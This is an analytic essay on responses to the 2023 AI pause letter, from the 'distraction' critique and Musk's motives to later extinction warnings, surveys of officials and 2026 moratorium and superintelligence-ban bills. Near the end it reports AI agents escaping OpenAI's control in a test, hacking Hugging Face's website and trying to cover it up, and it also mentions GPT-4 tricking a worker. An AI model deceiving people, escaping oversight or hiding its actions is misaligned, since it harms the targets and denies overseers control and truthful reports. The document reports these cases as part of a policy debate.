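Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most detailed version of this argument in their newsletter, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They went through the questions in the letter and answered each with a problem that already existed:

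- The institute feared floods of propaganda. They worried about people trusting wrong answers, and pointed out that the news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted by a machine.
- The institute asked whether to automate away all jobs. They pointed to artists whose work companies had used without paying, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic content from ChatGPT.
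- The institute feared losing control of civilisation. They feared hackers taking over AI assistants that have access to people's data.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that a pause treats AI too much like nuclear weapons. Language models are far cheaper to build, many people know how, and a compressed model about as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law. They were right that capable models quickly get cheaper to build, as DeepSeek later showed. But the laptop model is a poor example, because the institute only wanted to stop systems above GPT-4, which few companies could train in 2023. They also wrote that a pause does nothing about models already on the market, which is true, but the institute also asked for auditing and legal liability in its letter.

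In October, Bender (2023) took the argument to two House science subcommittees, telling them in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* that talk of malevolent thinking machines was "a deflection and a distraction". She called it a deflection because it located the danger in the technology and not in people's choices. Her remedies included disclosure of synthetic media and clear responsibility for what automated systems produce, which are close to the watermarking and liability that the institute wanted. In March, Obernolte, one of the two chairmen, had called a halt arbitrary.

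*Nature*'s editors added a political argument in June, in an editorial that the AI Now Institute excerpted as *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They wrote that if people imagine AI as an all-powerful machine, countries will race to have it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies. This is plausible, and some of it happened, since senators responded to the letter by talking about beating China, though they were also talking about China before the letter.

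### The institute's philosophy and Musk's signature

Other critics asked who was behind the letter. Many of them objected to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres blamed longtermists for the AI race, saying they had promoted human-level AI as "this messianic thing", persuaded billionaires to fund it, and were now panicking at the speed. The German critic Jürgen Geuter thought the signatories had read "way too much science fiction".

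This may be evidence about the institute, but it is much weaker evidence about the signatories. Most of the experts Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not share the apocalyptic fears. In a shorter account of their study for Communications of the ACM, they wrote that interviewees also worried about abusive conditions for the people who label training data and about AI's environmental effects. Bender lists the same two problems in her testimony.

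Musk was an easier target. He had given the institute $10 million in 2015 and served as an external adviser, and his foundation was still a major donor. LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman suspected that some executives wanted a pause out of self-interest, and Business Insider called Musk "Exhibit A." It had just reported that Twitter, which Musk owned, had bought about 10,000 GPUs. Fortune (2023) later reported that, according to a Nevada filing, he had incorporated an AI company in March, the month of the letter. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* extended the suspicion to the other signatories, arguing that a freeze at GPT-4's level would mainly hurt OpenAI and give their companies time to catch up.

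Tegmark called the theory about Musk "quite hilarious", but Musk did have a motive, since a freeze at that level would have let him catch up. It's harder to see what Bengio and Russell stood to gain. Hoffman also had an interest, as a director of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. In June Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

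### The optimists

PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that somebody had forged the signature of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, on the letter. LeCun actually thought that delaying research amounted to "a new wave of obscurantism", as he said in April in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI education company. A transcript is on the forum LessWrong as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*.

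LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. He compared planning the safety of human-level AI in 2023 to designing seat belts before cars existed. He thought people clever enough to build a superintelligence would very probably be clever enough to give it good objectives. Ng thought human-level AI might be 30 to 50 years away, so a six-month pause would make little difference. He rejected the institute's comparison with the Asilomar rules on DNA research because a virus could escape from a laboratory, whereas he saw no realistic risk of AI doing so. Like LeCun, he favoured more safety research. He also called transparency and auditing constructive proposals, so his position was closer to the institute's list than his tone suggested.

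A week later, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng wrote that fears about speculative risks distract people from "the real and present risks", and thanked Bender and Narayanan for their work. By then, people with very different aims were using this argument. Bender made it because she wanted stricter rules for AI companies. Ng also worried about bias and concentrated power, but one of his main fears was that alarm would slow the companies down.

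The investor Marc Andreessen went further in June in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen 2023), an essay published by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He divided people worried about AI into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the restrictions, after the two groups who supported Prohibition. He complained that the Baptists had no testable hypothesis, only the reply that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen. He also accused them of "already calling for physical violence", presumably because of the passage about airstrikes in the Time op-ed. If so, he repeated the reading that Yudkowsky had tried to correct in March.

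Ng and Andreessen both thought they were losing the argument. Ng wrote that the "doomsayers" had done much better than the optimists at shaping how people saw AI. Andreessen said he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the*). Both had reasons to exaggerate their opponents' success, but their complaints are still some evidence that the letter had got people's attention.

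### People who shared the fears

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, rejected the pause because he thought the research would happen in China instead. Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. People on all sides found the proposal too vague. Mitchell, like Kahn, asked which systems would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

### The supporters' case

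Supporters did not need to show that human-level AI was near. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that it might be wrong about how soon such AI would come, but that if it was right, the implications were profound. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter cited, also argued for preparing for unlikely disasters. This only partly answers Andreessen. People can take precautions against an event they cannot test for, but its probability still matters when the precautions are burdensome, and the institute gave no probability. However, the precaution it proposed was modest, a six-month pause for a handful of companies.

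The institute also gave examples for readers who thought human-level AI was hype. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model built to find medicines could design chemical weapons, and testers had got GPT-4 to trick a worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. The institute listed present harms among its concerns, including discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and said it had supported the EU's AI Act and the American standards agency's work on AI risk. "These are not mutually exclusive challenges," it wrote.

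The best argument for a public demand was that the laboratories were competing with each other. The institute believed that they would like to slow down but feared being overtaken, and that a commitment by all of them would remove this pressure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agreed that this was "sort of a collective action problem", although Mollman lists the remark among the objections. If Pichai was right, no company could solve the problem alone, so somebody had to propose an agreement.

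Some supporters valued the publicity. A technology columnist called the letter "a milestone in the march of existential AI dread toward mainstream awareness" in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. The institute said UNESCO had already used the letter to press governments for faster progress on AI ethics, which seems at odds with the claim that the letter drew attention away from ethics.

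Much of the dispute between LeCun and the people he called doomers is about what the first serious failure will look like. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun said that a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial showed real harm, as people had done with early cars and aircraft. Yudkowsky thought nobody would survive the first serious failure. If failures start small, LeCun's method works and pausing in advance wastes time.

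### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The critics seldom offered evidence that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it does in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments that began in February 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest were American.

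Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with opening lines, all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate harms, or all about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

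| Effect of reading about existential risk, compared with no headlines | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
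| Seriousness of immediate harms (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about anything else. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The only result that favours the critics is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall did not recur in the third study, which was larger. That study's figures imply a 95 per cent range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall that big.

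This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But a participant can rate two risks highly without having to choose between them, whereas committees have limited time for hearings and ministries have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Myers West's claim was about regulation and enforcement, and surveys of the public can't settle it.

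*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the institutional version of the distraction argument. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment than talk of extinction, and that the surge need not have distracted anyone. However, it accepts that executives can distract from current harms when they fight regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

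Britain is probably the critics' best example, because the government paid for work on frontier AI while passing no new law on AI's everyday harms. But ministers had decided to put off legislation before the letter came out. The EU covered both kinds of risk in one law.

### What officials repeated

| Argument | Commentators | Officials and politicians who said something similar |
|---|---|---|
| It distracts from present problems | Bender, Gebru, Mitchell, Myers West, Narayanan, Kapoor, Ng | Stowell and her Lords committee |
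| It exaggerates the danger | Bender, Narayanan, Kapoor, LeCun, Andreessen | The twelve MEPs, the Lords committee |
| Regulate products or uses, not research | LeCun, Narayanan, Kapoor | Biden, Donelan |
| Rivals would carry on | Hinton | Rounds, Sherman, Vestager |
| Nobody could make it work | Ng | Matheny, Booker, Tugendhat |
| Six months is far too short, so stop for longer | Yudkowsky | None in 2023 |

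Officials who made the same arguments as commentators may not have got them from commentators. Donelan's white paper came out too early for that, and anyone in Washington could have thought of the argument about China independently. The clearest case of borrowing is Scully telling Parliament that researchers cited in the letter had raised concerns about it. Those researchers wanted stricter regulation, but Scully used their complaint to defend a government that had just postponed regulation.

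The Lords committee made the distraction charge with different problems in mind from Bender's, which include surveillance and bad working conditions. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee's list of nearer dangers also included terrorist content and child sexual exploitation material, which are closer to a security ministry's concerns than to hers.

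### The same charge in 2026

In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk called for slower AI development, and critics accused them of distracting from AI's existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argued that the more immediate danger was letting the people who build AI decide how governments regulate it.

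The charge is stronger against these men than against the institute, since they sell the product and would benefit from writing its rules. But Lennard also noted that AI shares had fallen during the latest warnings, which is some evidence against the theory that executives talk about doom to attract investors.

It had also become harder to separate speculative harms from present ones. In July OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, the company Mitchell was working for when she criticised the letter. Independent researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation* on the same day as Lennard's article. In 2023 Ng had seen no realistic risk of escape.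 He was thinking of AI that could outsmart humanity, and these agents escaped OpenAI's control without doing that.

As LeCun had expected, the failure was small enough to learn from. But it happened during a test, and he had wanted governments to regulate products, not research. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, doubted that the next warning would be as clear, because future agents could be better at hiding what they had done.

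## Did the calls lead officials to take extreme risks more seriously?

A politician who rejects a pause may still become more worried about AI. Max Tegmark told Semafor in September 2023 that many people had been anxious about AI but had kept quiet "out of fear of being branded Luddite scaremongers". His main goal had been to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He thought the letter had succeeded, pointing to Senate hearings and to politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking questions.

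Other signatories agreed in the Future of Life Institute's six-month retrospective. Yoshua Bengio described "a groundswell of alarm" and said that governments had shown "great openness to dialogue". Stuart Russell compared governments before the letter to someone who gets an email from an alien civilisation announcing its arrival and sends an out-of-office reply. After the letter, he wrote, they came back to the office and read the email. Gary Marcus, however, saw a lot of talk and "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

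These people were judging their own letter, and most described what followed without showing that the letter caused it. Tegmark's point about hearings is weaker than it sounds because the Senate's homeland security committee had already held one on AI's risks and opportunities on 8 March, three weeks before the letter, with Jason Matheny among the witnesses.

### The extinction statement of 30 May

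The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had the idea of limiting it to one sentence. Hundreds of people signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 professors of AI.

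Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis also signed, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The new statement was much easier for the head of a lab to sign because it contained no call to stop anything. Hendrycks told the New York Times that he had left out a long list of remedies because it would have diluted the message.

The organisers chose the word "extinction" over "existential risk" because readers could take "existential risk" to mean many different things, according to an article excerpted by The Living Library. The article lists two politicians among the signatories, the California congressman Ted Lieu and Estonia's former president Kersti Kaljulaid.

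Nine weeks after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety wrote alongside its statement that people could still find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. Tegmark had therefore not entirely succeeded in making the subject safe to discuss. The letter may have made it respectable to worry about AI in general, but not to talk about human extinction.

Politicians responded quickly. Rishi Sunak shared the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 1 June, Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy that some scientists he had met were very worried that AI could overtake human thinking. Karine Jean-Pierre told reporters that the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities, much as she had said about the pause letter in March. Ponca City News' *Experts say AI poses 'extinction' level of risk* reported that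 the warning gave "another boost" to lawmakers and regulators who were already preparing to act. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said he and his staff had met more than 100 executives, scientists and other experts.

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, was the most prominent official to repeat the statement. She read it out on 13 September in her State of the Union speech, a yearly address to the European Parliament, introducing it as a recent warning from hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts. She then called for a global framework for AI and an international panel of scientists, like the one that assesses climate change.

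She quoted a warning of extinction but did not ask for a pause. In the same part of the speech, she offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers to train their models. Most of the evidence from 2023 is about what officials said, and this speech is a good reason to interpret that evidence cautiously.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The order of events matters because most of the plausible causes of officials' concern occurred within eleven weeks, from the launch of GPT-4 to the extinction statement.

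| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 25 January 2023 | An Oxford researcher tells the House of Commons science committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone |
| 14 March | OpenAI launches GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The pause letter and the Time op-ed come out |
| 30 March | Reporters at the White House laugh at a question about the op-ed |
| 20 April | Tom Tugendhat says people must be confident of controlling superhuman AI before anyone builds it |
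| 1 May | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 4 May | Biden and Harris meet the heads of leading laboratories |
| 24 May | Sunak and three laboratory chiefs issue a statement that mentions "existential threats" |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 29 June | The Commons holds a general debate on AI |
| 25 July | Senators discuss extinction with Bengio, Russell and Amodei |
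| 13 September | Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement |
| 1–2 November | Governments discuss loss of control, among other risks, at Bletchley Park |

British officials could already discuss extreme risks from AI 18 months before the letter. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), which mocked ministers for falling into a "strange elite cult", noted that the national AI strategy of September 2021 covered existential risk in only three paragraphs on the last page. Spiked took this as a sign that the government had sensibly thought the danger unlikely. But the strategy said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

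Members of the Commons science committee were also discussing extreme risks in early 2023. After the Oxford researcher's warning in January, the MP Katherine Fletcher asked executives from Google, Microsoft and BT about AI that makes long-term plans. The Microsoft executive replied that he didn't know what a long-term planning algorithm was, according to Spiked's *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is* (2023), which came out three weeks before the pause letter and presented the exchange as ridiculous.

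The change in Washington was bigger. In March, a question about everyone dying drew laughter in the White House briefing room. According to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, Schumer devoted one of the Senate's closed AI forums to "doomsday scenarios" in December, although he told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than many experts.

Richard Blumenthal's remarks help date this change. At the 16 May hearing, he read Altman an old statement of his that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." By the 25 July hearing, he was describing possible human extinction as a danger many experts had raised.

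At the May hearing, Blumenthal mistook a sentence about the end of humanity for one about unemployment, even though the pause letter had been public for seven weeks and he chaired the subcommittee most likely to write a law on AI. Whatever changed his mind probably happened, or first reached him, between the two hearings. One senator is a small sample, but few other officials spoke about the same danger twice in 2023.

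### What the rival explanations predict

If one event was the main cause of officials' concern, the timing of that concern and the people or documents officials cited should reflect it.

| Possible cause | When concern should rise | What officials should talk about or cite |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | From December 2022, with a jump in mid-March | Many kinds of harm, and their own experience of chatbots |
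| The pause letter and the op-ed | In the days after 29 March | The two texts, their authors and signatories, or loss of control |
| Hinton's departure from Google | In early May | Hinton |
| The laboratories' lobbying | After private meetings | Dangers the laboratories had described, and remedies they could accept |
| The extinction statement | After 30 May | The word "extinction", or the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war |

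ChatGPT and GPT-4 clearly explain much of the general attention to AI. *AI is 'intimidating,' 'dangerous'* (Lambert, Raasch and Vargas, 2023) reported that calls to regulate AI were growing in Congress after the pause letter, but Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, was talking about ChatGPT, which a friend had shown her, when she said its abilities were "kind of intimidating".

Newspapers followed a similar pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, found that the number of articles on AI rose strongly from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased most steeply, and those about long-term risks more modestly. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two annotators each read 400 news sentences that mentioned danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. The share that treated AI as the source of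 the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent by one annotator's count, and from 31 to 67.5 per cent by the other's. Fraud and other specific misuses seemed to drive the increase. Because the study divides the sentences at ChatGPT's release, it can't isolate the letter's effect.

The chatbots themselves are a weaker explanation for officials' talk of extinction. A senator who watches a chatbot write an essay may worry about cheating or jobs, but is unlikely to conclude that everyone might die unless somebody makes that argument. The chatbots probably made officials willing to listen to the people who were making it.

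The best evidence on whether the pause letter led officials to take extreme risks more seriously comes from the three weeks after it, before Hinton had left Google or the laboratory chiefs had signed anything. The twelve MEPs and the British minister Paul Scully responded to the letter by name, but the MEPs called parts of it alarmist and Scully spoke only of monitoring and standards. Tugendhat gave the only speech from those weeks that seriously engaged with superhuman AI, and he did not mention the letter.

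Experiments support part of Tegmark's theory. The existential-risk headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested made members of the public more worried, and the letter produced many such headlines. Officials read the news too, but the effect was small, and officials also heard from advisers and lobbyists.

Some legislators cite Geoffrey Hinton as their reason for worrying. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said that as long as "really thoughtful people, like Dr. Hinton" worried about the end of humanity, he didn't think Congress should ignore it. Hinton had spent decades on the research behind modern AI and had just left Google to speak freely, so he was harder to dismiss than an institute few politicians had heard of. He also hadn't signed the pause letter, so a politician could agree with him about the danger without seeming to support a pause.

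Company executives could show officials evidence that the Future of Life Institute did not have. Amodei testified in July that Anthropic had studied whether AI could help people make biological weapons. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could fill in all the missing steps. In *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, he says that his company had briefed a number of US officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting". He had an interest in saying so, but this is a direct account of officials becoming worried, and it does not involve the letter.

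Leach (2026) argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that industry strongly influenced what senators understood. She studied six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. But at the two 2023 hearings where senators discussed the most extreme risks, three of the six witnesses, Marcus, Russell and Bengio, were academics who had signed the pause letter. Senators heard about extinction from both the laboratories and the letter's signatories, sometimes at the same hearing.

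Governments' later actions fit the laboratories' influence slightly better. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, and at Bletchley several companies offered governments early access to their models. The laboratories had agreed to these measures, while the institute wanted binding rules. But an official frightened by the letter might still have preferred a voluntary promise to a law that would take two years, so these actions don't settle where the fear came from.

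Officials quoted the extinction statement more than any other warning. Von der Leyen read it out in full. In a later debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, an MP quoted it alongside warnings from Hinton and Russell, then added, "That is not scaremongering". The statement was only 22 words long, and it was safer to quote than a letter asking for a moratorium because it left politicians free to choose their own response. So officials may have quoted the statement even when the letter had worried them first.

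Concern was already rising in Britain when the statement came out, judging by Sunak's joint statement with the laboratory chiefs six days earlier. An article on Inforrm, a blog about media law, said that claims about an existential threat "seem to have jolted" him into action. So many people had made such claims by the summer that the article could be referring to any of them.

Some politicians had also been talking to researchers directly. One peer in the House of Lords debate of 24 July set aside mass surveillance, disinformation and the loss of 300 million jobs to spend a five-minute speech on existential risk, and thanked "a brilliant young AI researcher at Cambridge" for help (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Anyone counting references to open letters would miss this kind of influence.

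### Surveys and counts

A weekly count of words such as "extinction" in the Congressional Record and in Hansard, the official report of debates in the British Parliament, would help to separate these causes, but none seems to have been published for 2023. Members of Congress proposed 88 bills related to AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023, but these yearly totals don't show whether the increase began before or after the letter, and most of the bills had nothing to do with extinction.

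*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best survey of officials. It covered elected officials from American counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. The first wave, from 1 April to 29 May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, drew 524 complete responses. The second, from 9 May to 20 June 2023, drew 504. The questions were the same, but the samples were separate, so the survey can't show whether any particular official changed their mind.

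| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expected that effect to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Officials had been evenly divided about AI's long-term effects, but a year later pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than two to one. The survey question on this was part of an experiment, so its raw percentages should be read with a little caution.

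Hatz and colleagues also asked about many specific effects of AI, such as those on jobs, surveillance, democracy and the chance of a war between great powers. Officials became much gloomier about AI overall between the two years, but the survey found no statistically significant change in their views on any of these effects. The list did not include extinction or loss of control, so the survey cannot show whether growing worry about those risks explains the overall change.

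Officials may simply have become somewhat more worried about many ordinary harms, as the explanation based on ChatGPT predicts. The full results in the preprint by Hatz and colleagues lean towards pessimism on jobs, incomes, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. For each of these six, the 95 per cent range for the change excludes zero before the researchers correct for the number of questions tested, but none of the changes is statistically significant after the correction. Each official saw only some of the questions about specific effects, which made small changes harder to detect.

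The survey also can't show which event changed officials' minds, only that they were more concerned in the second wave than in the first. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letter, the op-ed and Hinton's departure all fell between the two waves. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, exactly halfway through the second wave, so comparing responses from before and after that date could test its effect, but Hatz and colleagues compared only the two years. They said they could not rule out other influences, though they noted that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation. The respondents were local officials, and most did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

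A few years after the calls, *What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined public statements on AI by every sitting member of Congress. It used one AI model to find the statements and another to score them, and some of the results were checked by hand. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and several of those talked only about beating China to it. The scores are noisy, and there is no earlier count to compare them with, but they suggest that talk of extinction had reached only a small group of legislators.

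None of the statements quoted in that post mentions the pause letter. Beyer named Hinton, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, cited experts who had helped create the technology. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, had interviewed Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2023, which is the most direct link in the post between either March text and a member of Congress.

Officials can also discuss extinction and remain unconvinced. One British parliamentary committee asked its witnesses whether large language models posed a limited or an existential risk. A professor said the risk was limited and thought that nuclear proliferation and climate change deserved a national response more, according to the evidence published by UK Parliament. The committee then asked Russell for his view. By then people felt safe having this kind of conversation, as Tegmark had wanted, but they could reach either conclusion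 about the risk.

The letter may still deserve credit that these sources would not show. The laboratory chiefs may have found it easier to sign a statement about extinction in May because thousands of people had signed a more demanding letter in March and survived the ridicule. But Altman had written about the danger in 2015, and in January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". The chiefs already held these views, and Hendrycks gave them a way to say so without promising to stop. On this evidence, the letter probably brought the subject to politicians' attention some weeks earlier, but Hinton and the laboratory chiefs seem to have done more to persuade them that it was serious.

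## Did a pause itself become something lawmakers would propose?

Richard Blumenthal was warning about human extinction by July 2023, but he settled on testing as the remedy. In September 2025 he backed a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, that would put the largest AI models through a federal evaluation programme. Developers who broke its rules would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A company that cooperated could go on training bigger models.

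Most politicians who came to take extreme risks seriously, including Ursula von der Leyen and Rishi Sunak, also did not call for a pause. Fearing superintelligence can be consistent with not wanting a pause, since someone who expects China to keep working on it may prefer that Americans build it first.

Very few legislators wanted to pause AI development in 2023. Of the members of Congress whom Fox News quoted in the two days after the pause letter was published, only Brian Mast supported a pause outright. Holly Elmore, who began organising the campaign group PauseAI US in 2023, recalls in her 2026 essay *Overton window shift amnesia* that AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was "all but impossible", both technically and politically.

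### From pausing GPT-4's successors to banning superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a shorter statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The signers included Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the 2023 letter; Geoffrey Hinton, who had rejected the six-month pause; and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

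The institute's pause letter would have delayed the next model that OpenAI or Google trained. Its 2025 statement would have prohibited a system that nobody had yet built, and would not have affected the next model or perhaps the one after that. A politician could therefore support the statement without asking any company to stop work immediately. But the halt had no time limit and would be very hard to lift, since the statement didn't say who would judge whether scientists agreed.

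A month before the statement, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that repeats the Time op-ed's case for a worldwide halt at much greater length. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, displayed the book in Congress in January 2026, less than three years after people in the White House briefing room laughed at the same claim.

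Sherman's gesture shows that a member of Congress could associate himself with the claim without expecting ridicule. It is much weaker evidence of support for the remedy, because displaying a book does not commit anyone to the policy in its last chapters.

### How Sanders arrived at a pause

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, came to the subject out of concern about jobs. In October 2025 his office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). On 25 March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, proposed to stop the construction of AI data centres. His office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), called this a "reasonable pause" in the development of AI.

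The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) contains the clearest documentary link between the 2023 calls and a proposal in Congress. The bill's findings, the opening passages in which its sponsors explain why they want the law, name the pause letter and mention Musk and Steve Wozniak among its signatories. They quote the letter at length, including the sentence asking governments to impose a moratorium. They also quote the superintelligence statement without naming it, but don't mention Yudkowsky or the op-ed.

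Sanders could use the letter for both of his arguments because its questions range from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. His bill would have stopped companies from building or upgrading data centres, but unlike the pause the letter asked for, it would have left them free to train anything they could on the machines they already had.

The conditions for ending the moratorium also went far beyond safety. Congress would first have to pass laws that:

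- make the government approve AI products before release;
- prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- protect electricity bills and the climate;
- give local communities a veto over new data centres;
- require union jobs at the sites.

Anyone who wanted only protection from superintelligence would have had to wait for Congress to agree on all of this. The bill is easier to understand as an attempt to gain bargaining power over an industry that has to keep building.

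In August Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, urging them to pause. Common Dreams reported that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not. In 2023 the institute had likewise called on companies to pause first and on governments to step in if they did not. On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quoted Sanders as arguing that society should not let companies make AI more advanced when their leaders admit they are losing control of it.

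### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill, which the two men unveiled on 23 September, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

The ban's reach depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's early September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the summary's wording, the ban could have applied to a product already on the market, in which case a new federal agency would have had to supervise its destruction.

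Later accounts of the bill describe a narrower ban. According to an Associated Press report of 23 September, carried in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

But Casar drew attention to another part of the ban, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion is easy to meet, since testers had got even GPT-4 to trick somebody. Regulators would presumably read it more narrowly, but a company could not be sure they would, and the penalties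 are harsh. People who break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which normally means that the government dissolves the firm.

The pause would apply to the most advanced systems and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. After that, companies would submit their plans to the department before developing such a system and would need its approval before releasing it to the public. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

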